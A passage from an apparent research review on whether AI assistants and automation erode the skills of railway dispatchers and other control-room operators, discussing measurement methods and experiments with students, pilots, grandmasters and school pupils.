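Asking dispatchers whether they have learned anything is much easier, but Endsley cites evidence that people judge their own situation awareness badly, which gives little reason to trust their answers. A dispatcher whose plans have improved since the assistant arrived may attribute this to her own progress, and she may mistake easier work for greater skill. She may also suspect that her employer wants to hear that the new software is a success, and answer accordingly.

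Surveys at a single point in time also can't establish that skill has declined, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) acknowledges in reviewing several that link AI use with less critical thinking. In one of them, knowledge workers who were more confident in generative AI for a task reported less critical thinking on it. Without an earlier measurement, we can't tell whether the AI changed these people or whether people who already disliked critical thinking were keener on the AI. Self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test, but they are useful for finding out whether dispatchers feel out of practice, because someone who feels rusty may ask for training.

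### What control-room studies usually measure

Most published work on control rooms measures something other than changes in skill and understanding. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) found 81 relevant studies and closely examined 25 recent ones on situation awareness, trust or explainability. Twenty covered situation awareness, 12 trust and 7 explainability. Four concerned electric power, two railways and one air traffic control. Only 11 of the 25 involved users in assessing the system.

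| Measure in the reviewed studies | What it records | What it leaves open about learning |
|---|---|---|
| SART, a rating scale | How aware the operator felt | Whether she was right |
| SPAM, questions during the task | What she can report, and how quickly, with the screens on | How she would do without the assistant's display |
| SACRI, questions about the state of the plant | Whether she has noticed how readings are changing | Whether she knows what to do about it |
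| Eye tracking, heart rate, skin response | Where she looks and how strained she is | What she understood |
| A single question about trust | How far she trusts a suggestion | Whether the trust is justified |
| Interviews after the task | What she remembers and can explain | Skills she can't describe |

Researchers could use any of these in a return-to-manual test, with the assistant off, before and after a long period. Used once with the assistant on, they measure how well the operator and the system work together that day. Mancuso and colleagues call for studies that follow operators over time. They selected papers on awareness, trust and explainability, so they may well have left out studies that measured learning, and their review is not evidence that none exist.

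### The AI4REALNET protocol

The most ambitious evaluation plan for these networks comes from AI4REALNET, the EU-funded project behind the workshop that Mussi and colleagues describe. The project covers power grids, railways and air traffic control. Its deliverable D4.1, *Evaluation and test protocols*, sets out the method for two validation campaigns in simulated networks. The protocol has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a summary of the project up to September 2025 on CORDIS, the European Commission's research site. According to its official description on CORDIS, the deliverable covers technical performance and scalability, robustness and safety, and the best balance between AI and human.

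Much of the project's evaluation tests the software, for example by measuring how well the system recovers from simulated cyberattacks and failures. The CORDIS summary also mentions protocols for workload, trust and user experience, and human-centred metrics that assess "co-learning, autonomy, and long-term impacts". That phrase is its closest reference to skill, but the summary doesn't name the indicators or explain how evaluators score them, and it never mentions deskilling.

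The missing details matter because "co-learning" could refer to several different measurements. It could be an indicator that rises when the AI adapts to the operator, even if she has learned nothing, a questionnaire about whether she feels she is learning, or a test of how well she works without the AI. Of these, only the test would detect deskilling. "Long-term impacts" is also vague, since evaluators could measure them over a year or ask operators to predict them after an afternoon. The public description therefore gives no evidence either way on whether the project tests for deskilling.

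Leyli-abadi and colleagues name deskilling as a risk that designers should reduce and operators' continuous learning as a goal, but their framework includes no test for either. They also point out that the current version of GridOptions, an AI tool already in use in a grid control room, doesn't directly address learning.

The AI4REALNET project's Human Assessment Module estimates an operator's current cognitive performance and stress from an electrocardiogram, so that the system can adjust how much it does by itself. Low stress may mean that a dispatcher has the situation under control or that she hasn't noticed a second train.

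### Other projects, and some closer attempts

Planned measures in other fields also mostly concern the help AI gives. SESAR JU, the European air traffic research partnership, describes an assistant for air traffic controllers with a target of recognising 80% of their requests, along with monitoring of their workload and attention. That target measures how well the software recognises requests, not how skilled the controllers are. On the railways, Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026), which concerns automatic train operation and not AI advice, identifies deskilling as an operational risk and links such risks to business costs. A railway would need something like the −5 in the example to quantify this risk.

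Outside dispatching, *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) plans to compare how long operators of a particle detector at CERN take to notice faults with and without AI. This comparison measures how much the AI helps, but the same records could also be used to study learning. If operators took longer from month to month to notice faults without AI, that would be a warning sign of declining skill, though the remaining unaided faults might have become harder.

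*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) noted that no standard protocol existed for evaluating AI assistants. It pointed to a study of a virtual assistant that scored human learning with questions and tests after each task, alongside performance and usability. The paper suggested that this kind of evaluation could also address deskilling. Tests given right after a task would mostly measure what people remember for a few minutes, so measuring deskilling would require repeating them much later with the assistant off.

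*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes a set of metrics that includes drift in unaided capability, which is what a return-to-manual test measures. The paper tests the metrics only on simulated agents, whose skill rises and falls by rules written for the simulation, and leaves testing them on real people over time to future work.

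## Experiments that take the aid away

Two experiments with students follow the return-to-manual design fairly closely, one over nine weeks and the other over two days. Researchers have also tested experienced airline pilots, but usually without knowing how skilled the same pilots were before. The aids in these studies were a calculator, a scripted diagnostic tool and ordinary airliner automation, not the kind of AI assistant railways are now developing.

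### Nine weeks of flight planning

In *Cognitive skill degradation*, a master's thesis at Iowa State University, Volz (2018) first looked for the skills most at risk. She interviewed six pilots, three of them flight instructors, for about an hour each and had them plan a flight from Ames, Iowa, to Minneapolis while talking through their decisions. The interviews produced a list of 13 mental skills, and the pilots thought novices had most trouble with calculating and estimating. The pilots let software do the exact calculations but estimated the answers themselves so that they would notice if a result looked wrong. They considered it vital to learn the calculations by hand first, because this gives a pilot a feel for which numbers are plausible.

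Volz concluded that calculation and estimation were especially likely to fade without practice. The interviews only weakly support this, since a skill that is hard to learn isn't necessarily lost quickly. Her experiment tested the idea more directly.

She recruited 59 undergraduates who had never planned a flight and taught them to use an E6-B, a circular slide rule that pilots use for navigation and fuel sums. One question gave them a wind from 240° at 38 knots, a course of 300° and an airspeed of 165 knots, and asked for the heading and the speed over the ground. The wind comes from 60° to the left of the course, so the pilot has to point the aircraft to the left by an angle $a$:

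$$\sin a = \frac{38 \sin 60^\circ}{165}, \qquad a \approx 11.5^\circ$$

The heading is therefore about 288.5°. The ground speed is 165 cos 11.5° − 38 cos 60°, or about 143 knots. A pilot who forgot the wind would underestimate the time needed to fly 500 nautical miles by 28 minutes, and might take too little fuel. Other questions were simpler, such as how long a trip of 524 nautical miles takes at 125 knots.

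Each student had to complete a practice test without errors before starting. The students then answered six questions in each of five sessions, held two weeks apart. Volz assigned them at random to three groups. The manual group always used the slide rule. The automated group used it in the first and last sessions and a tablet version in between, while the alternating group switched tools every session. Thirteen students dropped out, which left 46. The table shows the share of correct answers.

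| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Alternating | 0.75 | 0.90 (tablet) | 0.45 | 0.95 (tablet) | 0.47 |
| Automated | 0.78 | 0.95 (tablet) | 0.97 (tablet) | 0.97 (tablet) | 0.37 |

With the tablet, students got nearly everything right, and the automated group appeared to improve over the first four sessions. Without the tablet, that group answered barely two in six questions correctly.

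In the table, the automated group's score fell from 0.78 to 0.37 and the manual group's from 0.73 to 0.50, so the automated group's fell by 0.18 more, or about one question out of six. The alternating group's score fell by 0.05 more than the manual group's, or a third of a question. Volz found that the automated group's scores dropped significantly more than the manual group's, by 0.40 against 0.20 (p = 0.045). Her figures differ slightly from the table's, probably because she could calculate a change only for students who came to both sessions. No other pair of groups differed significantly.

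The experiment appears in three publications, so they count as one piece of evidence. Volz, Yang and colleagues first reported it in *An Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Information Automation* (2016). Volz and her supervisor, Michael Dorneich, published it with the interviews in *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning* (2020).

### Did the tablet do it?

Volz overstates her results when she calls her hypothesis, that the aid would cause a larger loss of skill than manual work, "fully supported". The groups' scores in the last session, 0.50, 0.47 and 0.37, did not differ significantly. Based on the standard errors in the thesis, the gap of 0.13 between the manual and automated groups has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.33 in favour of the manual group to 0.07 in favour of the automated one. The groups did differ significantly in how far their scores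 dropped, but the automated group dropped further partly because it had started slightly higher. A group that starts with a lucky score will tend to drop more the next time, whatever it does in between.

The thesis also gives two starting scores for the automated group, 0.78 in the table and 0.95 in the text. The lower number is almost certainly right, because it fits the reported drop of 0.40 and the statement that the groups did not differ at the start. The 0.95 matches the group's session 2 score, including the standard error, so it probably comes from the wrong column.

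The most surprising result is that the manual group lost skill despite practising every two weeks. Nearly all of the loss came between the first session and the second. The students had passed a practice test minutes before the first session, so their score of 0.73 partly reflected what was still fresh in their minds. After that, nobody told them which answers were wrong. Practice without feedback made them faster, cutting their time from 12 minutes in session 2 to 6.8 in the last session, but it didn't make them more accurate. They still got half the answers wrong. With feedback, such as a pilot gets when the fuel gauge reading doesn't match her plan, they might have recovered, which would have widened the gap between them and the automated group.

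The scores could also reflect ordinary forgetting, with the tablet having no effect on the students' skill. Each group made its second attempt by hand after a different gap. The manual group scored 0.53 after two weeks, the alternating group 0.45 after four weeks, and the automated group 0.37 after eight weeks. To find out whether using the tablet slowed or sped up forgetting, Volz would have needed another group that did no flight planning for eight weeks. The lack of such a group matters less for a railway, where the manual group is the right comparison because a dispatcher without an assistant would do the work by hand.

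Differences in effort were clearer than differences in accuracy. In the last session, the automated group took 10 minutes, compared with 6.8 for the manual group, and rated its workload more than twice as high. Both differences were significant. The alternating group's workload was the same at the end as at the start. A test that measures only accuracy may therefore miss an early sign of lost skill, when people can still do the task but find it slow and tiring.

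The experiment provides less evidence about estimation, which the pilots had stressed in the interviews. All the questions asked for a calculated answer, and nobody tested whether students could still spot an implausible one. The tablet was also a very limited aid. It gave no advice, and the instructions told students exactly where to enter the numbers to prevent mistakes. The students had learned to use the slide rule in one session, so their forgetting it is limited evidence about whether dispatchers would forget how to run a railway.

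### Finding faults in a space capsule

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested aids that were closer to a dispatcher's assistant than a calculator is. The aids diagnosed a problem and in some cases proposed or carried out a solution. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule, which normally ran by itself. When something broke, the student had to identify which of nine faults had occurred, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took.

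Manzey and colleagues trained the students on one day and tested them on the next, in five blocks of 40 minutes with six faults each. Everyone worked without an aid in the first and last blocks. In the three blocks between them, one group continued by hand and each of the others had a different aid:

- a diagnosis of the fault
- a diagnosis and a list of actions to take
- a diagnosis and a plan, which the software carried out once the student confirmed it

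This last aid, the most automated, gave the best results while it was on. Its users ordered the correct repair after 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 seconds for users of the other aids, and they kept the oxygen level closer to the target.

Students did better on returning to manual work than Bainbridge's argument would suggest. After two hours of receiving ready-made diagnoses, they were no worse at diagnosing faults themselves, and they had become faster. The study could easily have missed a small loss of accuracy, because starting scores were already between 81% and 86% and each group had only 14 members. But the gain in speed is evidence that the students were still learning.

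The results were different for keeping the oxygen steady. Students who had done this themselves in every block, with either of the less automated aids, were much better at it in the last block than in the first. Those whose software had done it for them got slightly worse. The difference between the most automated aid and the other two combined was significant (p < 0.05), but Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak. Most of the gap came from the improvement of the students who had done the task themselves. The students had also learned the task only the day before, so they had little skill to lose. Manzey and colleagues describe the result as a decline in skill, but upskilling inhibition is a better description.

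### Why diagnosis held up

Lack of practice didn't hurt the students' diagnosis, even though all three aids supplied the diagnosis for them, probably because the students kept checking it. The researchers had warned them that the aid could be wrong, and they looked at about 93% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis before accepting it. Someone who checks a diagnosis against the tank levels and flow rates is practising much of what she would do to find the fault herself. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, this corresponds to a dispatcher who thinks through nearly all the cases the assistant handles.

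An earlier experiment with almost the same task supports this explanation. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, Lorenz and colleagues found in 2002 that people did better after the aid failed completely if they had used the more automated of two aids. That aid acted by itself unless the user objected within a fixed time. Its users had spent more time checking the diagnosis, perhaps because they had nothing else to do while they waited. The two groups worked under different time pressure, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that what people do while the aid is working can matter more than how much of the task it automates.

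But people can look at readings without thinking about them. At the end of the fourth block, Manzey and colleagues had the aid give a wrong diagnosis. Eighteen of the 42 students who had an aid accepted it. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but had spent no longer on each reading than usual. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. A dispatcher who has to open the train's details before approving a plan could likewise do so without noticing that the train is too long for the yard, and a log of her clicks would suggest that she had checked carefully.

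A second experiment by Manzey and colleagues tested the effect of experience with the aid. All 88 students used the most automated version. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start, and for the other half it worked correctly until the end. Students who had seen it fail early then checked 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen it fail early accepted the diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference.

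This experiment measured trust, checking and errors with the aid on throughout. Without a return-to-manual test, it can't show whether experience with the aid changed anyone's own skill. It supports one step in the argument by Singh and colleagues that an occasionally faulty system keeps people in practice. The students' trust recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking stayed at the higher level for the rest of the session. If checking maintains the skill of diagnosing, one early failure could help preserve that skill for some time. However, the session lasted only two hours, so it is unclear whether a dispatcher would still check more carefully months later.

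### Eighteen experiments on the degree of automation

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the data of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* to see whether the effects of automation depend on its degree. More automation meant better performance and less workload when it worked, but when it failed, people who had relied on a higher degree of automation coped worse and had poorer situation awareness.

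The meta-analysis makes the pattern in the space capsule more believable than one small experiment could. It doesn't prove that more automation causes more deskilling, because it looked at how people perform when automation fails. At that moment, as Bainbridge warned, an operator can struggle simply because she lacks a current picture of the process. The poorer situation awareness makes this explanation quite plausible.

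Individual experiments also disagree, as the two on life-support systems do. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995) in which people made planning decisions more slowly after an aid was removed. The slowdown was greatest in the group whose expert system had proposed a decision for them to approve. That task is closer to dispatching than keeping oxygen steady is, and people's thinking did suffer in it. The difference may be that a diagnosis can be right or wrong and the students had readings to check it against, while it is less obvious what to check a plan against.

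### Airline pilots without the computer

Students in these experiments had used an aid for hours or weeks, but the psychologist Steve Casner and his colleagues tested people who had worked with automation for most of their careers. In their 2014 study, covered by Inside Science, 16 airline pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Casner's team switched off different parts of the automation and recorded mistakes large enough to matter on a real flight.

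The pilots could still fly by hand. Only two of the 16 said they practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the display that shows them how to steer switched off. But when they flew that way, they strayed from their course on the way into the airport on just one of 48 occasions. Their main weakness was holding the right speed after breaking off a landing, which is a very busy moment.

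The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them. Nearly all could still tune the old radio beacons and fly to one. But seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must give up the landing if she can't see the runway, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. They remembered how the equipment worked but lost track of where they were and what came next.

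Casner's team also gave the pilots faulty instruments and secretly disabled the warnings. The pilots had kept their ability to notice a problem better than their ability to work out what to do about it. When an altimeter went wrong, all 16 remarked that something was odd. But all five who did not look at the other altimeters then left their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who looked.

Casner explained the difference to Inside Science by comparing hand-eye skills to riding a bicycle: "once you learn them well they tend to stick around". Cognitive skills, by contrast, require a person to stop and think about the situation. Some of the evidence on flying by hand is less reassuring. Volz cites a 2008 study by Gillen, which found that pilots of highly automated aircraft had lost much of their basic instrument flying skill but were still confident they had it.

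Every couple of minutes, Casner's team asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the navigation computer on, compared with 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots who follow along while the computer navigates keep their skills. This fits what happened to the students who checked their diagnoses, but the pilots may have made mistakes because they were distracted that day, even if their skills were intact. And with 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anything from very weak to very strong.

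The bigger weakness is that nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, and the study had no comparison group of similar pilots who still navigated by hand. The pilots said they had once been trained thoroughly with radio beacons but no longer practised. That makes a decline likely, but we don't know how many mistakes they would have made at their best. The study is good evidence of what experienced people can't do without the aid, but weaker evidence that the aid is the reason.

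### Pilots who stopped flying

If disuse weakens skill, people who stop working altogether should lose skill too. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups of eight airline pilots in Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 simulators. The aerospace company Honeywell ran the study, and the US Federal Aviation Administration paid for it. One group met the legal requirement for recent flying. The others had last flown their aircraft 6 to 12 months or 12 to 24 months earlier. All the pilots worked through seven scenarios on a flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles, including a change of plan from air traffic control.

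Knowledge of the automation, such as what the flight management system and autopilot do and how they affect each other, seemed to fade most. Among the mental skills, collecting information, combining it and estimating appeared more vulnerable than predicting, planning and communicating. Pilots who had been away for more than a year also collected and combined information and made estimates slightly less often. Lubold and colleagues add that time away did not fully explain the results. Each group had eight people, so one unusually good pilot can shift the result. The groups were also made up of different people, so some differences may have existed before anyone stopped flying.

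These pilots had stopped using the automation as well as their own skills, so the study doesn't show what happens to someone who works with an assistant every day. But it helps to distinguish losing a mental model of the assistant from losing one of the railway. The pilots' model of the automation had faded, which corresponds to the first kind of loss. A dispatcher who approves the assistant's plans every day keeps using her model of the assistant but uses her model of the railway less. If she then takes a year's leave, both may fade, and when she comes back she may trust a forecast because she has forgotten which delays it leaves out.

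The finding that planning held up seems to conflict with Casner's finding that pilots often didn't know what came next. The results probably differ because the pilots in the 2024 study could use their autopilot and flight management system, while Casner's pilots had to navigate without the computer. Planning a few steps ahead is much easier when a screen shows the route. How well people seem to have kept a skill therefore depends on which aids researchers take away, and if they leave the map on, they may miss a decline.

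### Which skills fade first, and what that means for dispatchers

Three kinds of skill look most likely to decline. People can lose procedures they learned recently and never used much within weeks, as happened with the slide rule. Experienced people who stop tracking a process themselves seem to have trouble doing so when they must. The ability to gather scattered information and make a rough estimate from it also appears to suffer. Hand-eye skills last longer, at least if people once learned them well. Dispatchers, however, steer nothing by hand, and nearly all of their skill is of the kind that did badly in these tests.

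Some of a dispatcher's work is very close to what the researchers measured in the flight-planning experiment. Working out how long a freight train needs to clear the track takes the same calculation as working out a pilot's time en route. A dispatcher who has done it for fifteen years is unlikely to lose the skill in nine weeks, as a student might. Judging from the experiment's effort ratings, she would probably become slower before she started making mistakes, and on a quiet morning nobody would notice. With one track closed and three people waiting on the phone, a few extra minutes per calculation could make her miss a gap between trains.

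Keeping track of the railway is a greater worry. The Boston dispatchers work out delays from overheard radio calls, which means gathering scattered information and estimating from it. If an assistant forecasts every arrival, they won't need to do this on most days, just as pilots seldom need to navigate by radio beacon. A dispatcher has one advantage over Casner's pilots. Drivers, crews and stations keep calling her about the trains, and each call makes her think about the traffic again, whereas pilots on a long flight have few interruptions. The calls also keep her in practice at coordinating with other people, until the assistant starts sending the messages itself.

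A dispatcher's assistant may also be harder to check than the students' diagnostic aid. The students needed two to four readings to confirm most faults. To confirm that a freight train should be held, a dispatcher has to consider the connection, the yard switch, the crew's hours and whatever the assistant took into account that she can't see. If checking preserved the students' skill at diagnosis, she will need more time on each case to get the same protection, and she has less time than they did.

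Jamieson and Skraaning would object to this reasoning. They hold that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and they would rather build up knowledge from complex work settings than deduce it from experiments. Their objection is convincing about numbers, because a railway can't use students' loss of one question in six to predict how many points its dispatchers will lose in a year. It is less convincing about what to look for, because dispatchers also forget and lose attention. An unaided test for dispatchers should time their answers, record how hard they found the work, and remove the forecasts along with the recommendations.

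## Experiments on learning from AI advice and displays

The students in Manzey and colleagues' study got better at diagnosing faults even while an aid supplied the diagnosis, probably because they kept checking it. Other researchers have varied what an aid shows people, and when, to find out what makes them learn. The experiments closest to control-room work used special displays and no AI, while those with AI advice concern food, chess, school mathematics and programming.

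### Six months at a simulated plant

In the 1990s Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente had students run DURESS II, a simulated plant that heats and distributes water, for six months. As Hajdukiewicz and Vicente describe the plant in *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change*, two streams of water feed two reservoirs, and either stream can supply either reservoir. The operator uses eight valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep one reservoir at 40°C and the other at 20°C while meeting a changing demand for water from each.

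One group saw the standard display for such plants, a diagram of the physical parts. It shows how far each valve is open, but operators must work out the effects themselves. The other group's display also showed the underlying functions, such as whether more water and heat are entering a reservoir than leaving it. This approach, called *ecological interface design*, shows people the limits a process must stay within and lets them choose how to act. A railway version might show every gap between trains that is long enough for the freight train, without indicating which train to hold.

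The functional display helped while it was on. Its users noticed faults sooner, diagnosed them more accurately and corrected them faster, according to *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, a report on the six-month study. The report also describes substantial differences between individuals.

It is harder to establish what the students learned. They wrote "control recipes", instructions for running the plant the way they did, and at the end each group switched to the other group's display. According to the summary in *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces* (Borst, Visser and colleagues, 2019), students who had worked with the functional display for six months gained skill, and some organised their knowledge around functions and goals. But others using the same display didn't think about what the graphics meant, their knowledge stayed shallow,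 and they came to depend on the display.

Nobody had taught the students how to use the display, and Borst and colleagues think this may explain why some never discovered what it was good for. They also point out that hindsight may have distorted the recipes. Still, few other studies have followed people for months at something like a control desk and then taken their display away.

### Coping when the plant changes

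Hajdukiewicz and Vicente saw problems with the earlier comparisons. In a live simulation, the same broken valve can cause serious trouble for one student, minor trouble for another and none for a third who isn't using it. And if users of the functional display handle faults better, they may just perform better with that display in general. To show that the display helps people adapt, researchers need to find that its users' performance drops less than other people's when something changes.

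The researchers therefore changed the plant in the same way for everybody. Sixteen engineering students, eight with each display, started up the plant 80 times over about 25 hours, in sessions of roughly an hour a day. For most of the first 60 trials, the parts responded at their normal speed. In the last 20, the researchers multiplied the response times by factors from 0.1 to 10, so a heater could have its time constant raised from 15 seconds to 150.

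| Increase when the plant's speed changed | Physical display | Functional display |
|---|---|---|
| Total time to complete the start-up | 43% | 24% |
| Time to reach the targets for the first time | 99% | 93% |
| Time spent swinging around the targets before settling | 112% | 58% |

The students with the functional display were already faster before the change, and the change set them back less. It added about as much to their time to reach the targets as it did for the others, but they were much better at staying there. Staying at a target is the manual skill that Bainbridge expected operators to lose.

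The researchers also tried to measure what the students were controlling. Someone who follows a fixed recipe sets the valves the same way each time and gets different temperatures, while someone who aims at the function varies the valve settings and gets much the same temperature path. The functional display encouraged students to aim at the function. Most students without it relied on recipes, although a minority reasoned out the missing information. A dispatcher who always holds the freight train, whatever its length, is also following a recipe.

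The functional display stayed on during the changed trials, so this experiment doesn't show whether its users' skills would have transferred to working without it. It supports the narrower claim that people who can see how a process works cope better when it starts to behave differently, which is still useful for a railway.

### An air traffic display that disappears

Borst and colleagues did remove the display. They trained 16 aerospace students at Delft University of Technology to keep aircraft apart on a simplified radar screen. All learned five rules of thumb that controllers use, such as turning the slower of two crossing aircraft so that it passes behind the faster one. Half also had the Solution Space Diagram, a display that marks the combinations of speed and heading that would bring an aircraft too close to another.

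The diagram rests on simple geometry. Seen from aircraft B, aircraft A is on course for trouble if it is moving towards a circle around B that it must not enter. If the circle has radius $r$ and the aircraft are a distance $d$ apart, the dangerous directions lie within an angle $\theta$ on either side of the straight line to B:

$$\sin\theta = \frac{r}{d}$$

With a required separation of 5 nautical miles, the angle is just under 10° when the aircraft are 30 miles apart and about 19° when they are 15 miles apart. On the diagram this range of directions appears as a triangle that widens as the aircraft approach each other, so a student can see a conflict getting urgent. She can also see that the rule of thumb works because passing behind the faster aircraft takes a small turn and leaves plenty of free space.

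The training took two half-days with one day in between. On the second half-day, everyone revised for ten minutes and then practised for about an hour with the plain radar, without the diagram, before the test. Each of the five test scenes had three aircraft. In two scenes, the third aircraft meant that the rule of thumb would cause a new conflict, so these scenes tested transfer. Borst and colleagues left out two students, one from each group, whose behaviour differed markedly from the rest.

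No aircraft came too close in these scenes, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how well or how quickly they solved conflicts. In the easier of the two unfamiliar scenes, one student in each group turned the wrong aircraft. In the harder one, three of the seven students without the diagram did, compared with one of the seven who had trained with it, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

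The students' thinking differed more. They spoke aloud as they worked, and two evaluators analysed the recordings without knowing what each student had trained with. In 11 of 35 cases, students who had used the diagram began by weighing possible solutions against wider aims, such as getting aircraft to their exit points without causing new conflicts, compared with 4 of 35 cases for the other students. The students who had used the diagram also sent aircraft on shorter detours in four of the five scenes. Three of those four differences were only just significant, and with five comparisons they are weak evidence by themselves, though they are consistent with what the students said.

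The more thorough diagram group tended to take longer, though not significantly so. In one type of scene, several of its members also turned aircraft back towards their exits too early and had to correct them. Expert controllers try to keep their own workload down, so slower and more elaborate thinking isn't obviously a step towards expertise. Some of it may also have been confusion at losing the diagram. The experiment shows a change in how novices approached a problem after a few hours' training. It is unknown whether the change would last or would happen in experienced controllers.

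### Explanations with and without an answer

These displays leave the decision to the person, whereas most AI assistants propose one. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn from such proposals. Participants made nutrition decisions with advice from a simulated AI. They weren't asked to study nutrition, so anything they learned from the advice was *incidental learning*, a by-product of doing the task.

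In one experiment, participants saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation of it before they chose. They made better decisions than people without help, but they learned nothing measurable. In another, participants made their own choice before seeing the recommendation and explanation. Their decisions also improved, but they didn't learn. In a third, participants saw only the explanation and had to draw the conclusion themselves. They made better decisions and also learned.

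For the blocked track, the explanation alone would be "this freight train's tail blocks the junction if the yard switch sticks, and the switch sticks one time in five". A dispatcher who reads only that has to decide what to do. If the message also includes "hold the freight train until 8:06", she can follow that instruction without reading the explanation.

The second arrangement's failure is surprising because people often suggest that users should commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they don't simply copy it. Committing first doesn't seem to be enough if a ready answer follows, since a participant who has guessed wrong can switch to the AI's answer without finding out where her own reasoning failed. Answers given afterwards may still teach people in other settings. In Borst and colleagues' experiment, students could be told how their solution compared with a prepared one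 as part of their training, and they knew they were there to learn.

### Choosing the help to suit the person

Perhaps no single kind of help is best for everybody. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues had software choose the kind of help for each decision through reinforcement learning, a method that uses past results to identify which choices work best. The researchers used records of earlier participants to derive one set of choices aimed at accurate decisions and another aimed at learning.

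Two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, tested choosing help for accuracy and choosing help for learning. People whose help was chosen for accuracy made more accurate decisions than those with other kinds of support. Choosing help for learning worked only some of the time. One likely reason is that accuracy is visible after every decision, while learning shows up only later, when the person works alone. A railway that tuned its assistant to reduce delays would find learning even harder to observe, since it may never see its dispatchers work alone.

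A second study by Buçinca and colleagues had clearer results. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared ordinary explanations, which give reasons for the AI's choice, with contrastive ones, which predict what the person would probably choose and then explain why the AI's choice is different. In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations improved participants' independent decisions significantly more than ordinary explanations did, and the decisions participants made with the AI's help were just as accurate.

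Unlike the explanation-only condition, this arrangement keeps the recommendation, which makes it more attractive for a control room, where leaving it out might delay trains. A contrastive message could read: "Sending the freight train first looks better because the commuter train loses only two minutes. But the freight train is too long for the yard." This addresses the specific mistake a dispatcher is likely to make, which an ordinary list of reasons might not.

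A dispatcher's choice is harder to predict than an experiment participant's. Participants face similar questions, and hundreds of people's answers show which mistakes are common. A control room may have only a few dozen dispatchers, each with her own habits, and the assistant has partly shaped their logged decisions. If the software predicts that a dispatcher would send the freight train first when she was already going to hold it, the explanation corrects a mistake she never made. An expert who gets several such explanations in a shift will probably stop reading them.

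### What chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The participants in these experiments were all novices or close to it. An experienced dispatcher would gain most from ideas that nobody in the control room has had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such ideas in AlphaZero, a chess program that became superhuman by playing itself, without studying human games.

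AlphaZero doesn't explain its moves, so the researchers had to extract the ideas behind them from its internal workings. They looked for patterns in the network's activity that distinguished positions where it preferred one plan over another, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. Most candidates would be useless to a person, so the researchers kept only those that seemed to go beyond what human games contain and that a weaker version of the program could learn from a few examples. For each remaining concept, they picked positions that showed it clearly.

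Four top grandmasters then tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's choices in them, and worked on new positions built on the same concepts. All four improved. This is the most direct evidence that experts can gain new understanding from an AI system and apply it to cases they haven't seen.

The study tested only four grandmasters. It had no comparison group that practised on the same positions without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from getting used to unusual puzzles. The grandmasters were also given the final positions soon after the lesson, so the study doesn't show whether they still used the concepts months later or won more games with them.

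The grandmasters learned these concepts from examples the researchers chose, not from playing with AlphaZero's help. The researchers found the concepts, discarded the ones that couldn't be taught, picked clear examples and gave the grandmasters time to think. A dispatcher who sees one strange rerouting on a busy morning gets none of this help. She doesn't know whether it reflects a general idea or just that day's traffic, and she won't see another example until the same circumstances recur.

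Learning from AI is also harder in railway dispatching than in chess. AlphaZero found its ideas in a game with fully specified rules, whereas a railway assistant works from data that may omit problems such as a sticking yard switch. A surprising plan could therefore be a discovery or a mistake. The grandmasters could assume that AlphaZero's move was good and focus on why, but a dispatcher has to judge whether the plan is good before learning from it.

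### Generative AI in classrooms and programming

Randomised studies of generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, have an advantage over most work on AI advice because they compare people who learned with AI to people who learned without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known one, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with nearly a thousand pupils in a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was instructed to give hints prepared with teachers without giving away the solution. The rest had only their books and notes. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

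| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

If pupils without AI scored 60 points on the exam, a result 17% worse would be about 50. This upskilling inhibition apparently happened because pupils who had the chatbot used it to get answers.
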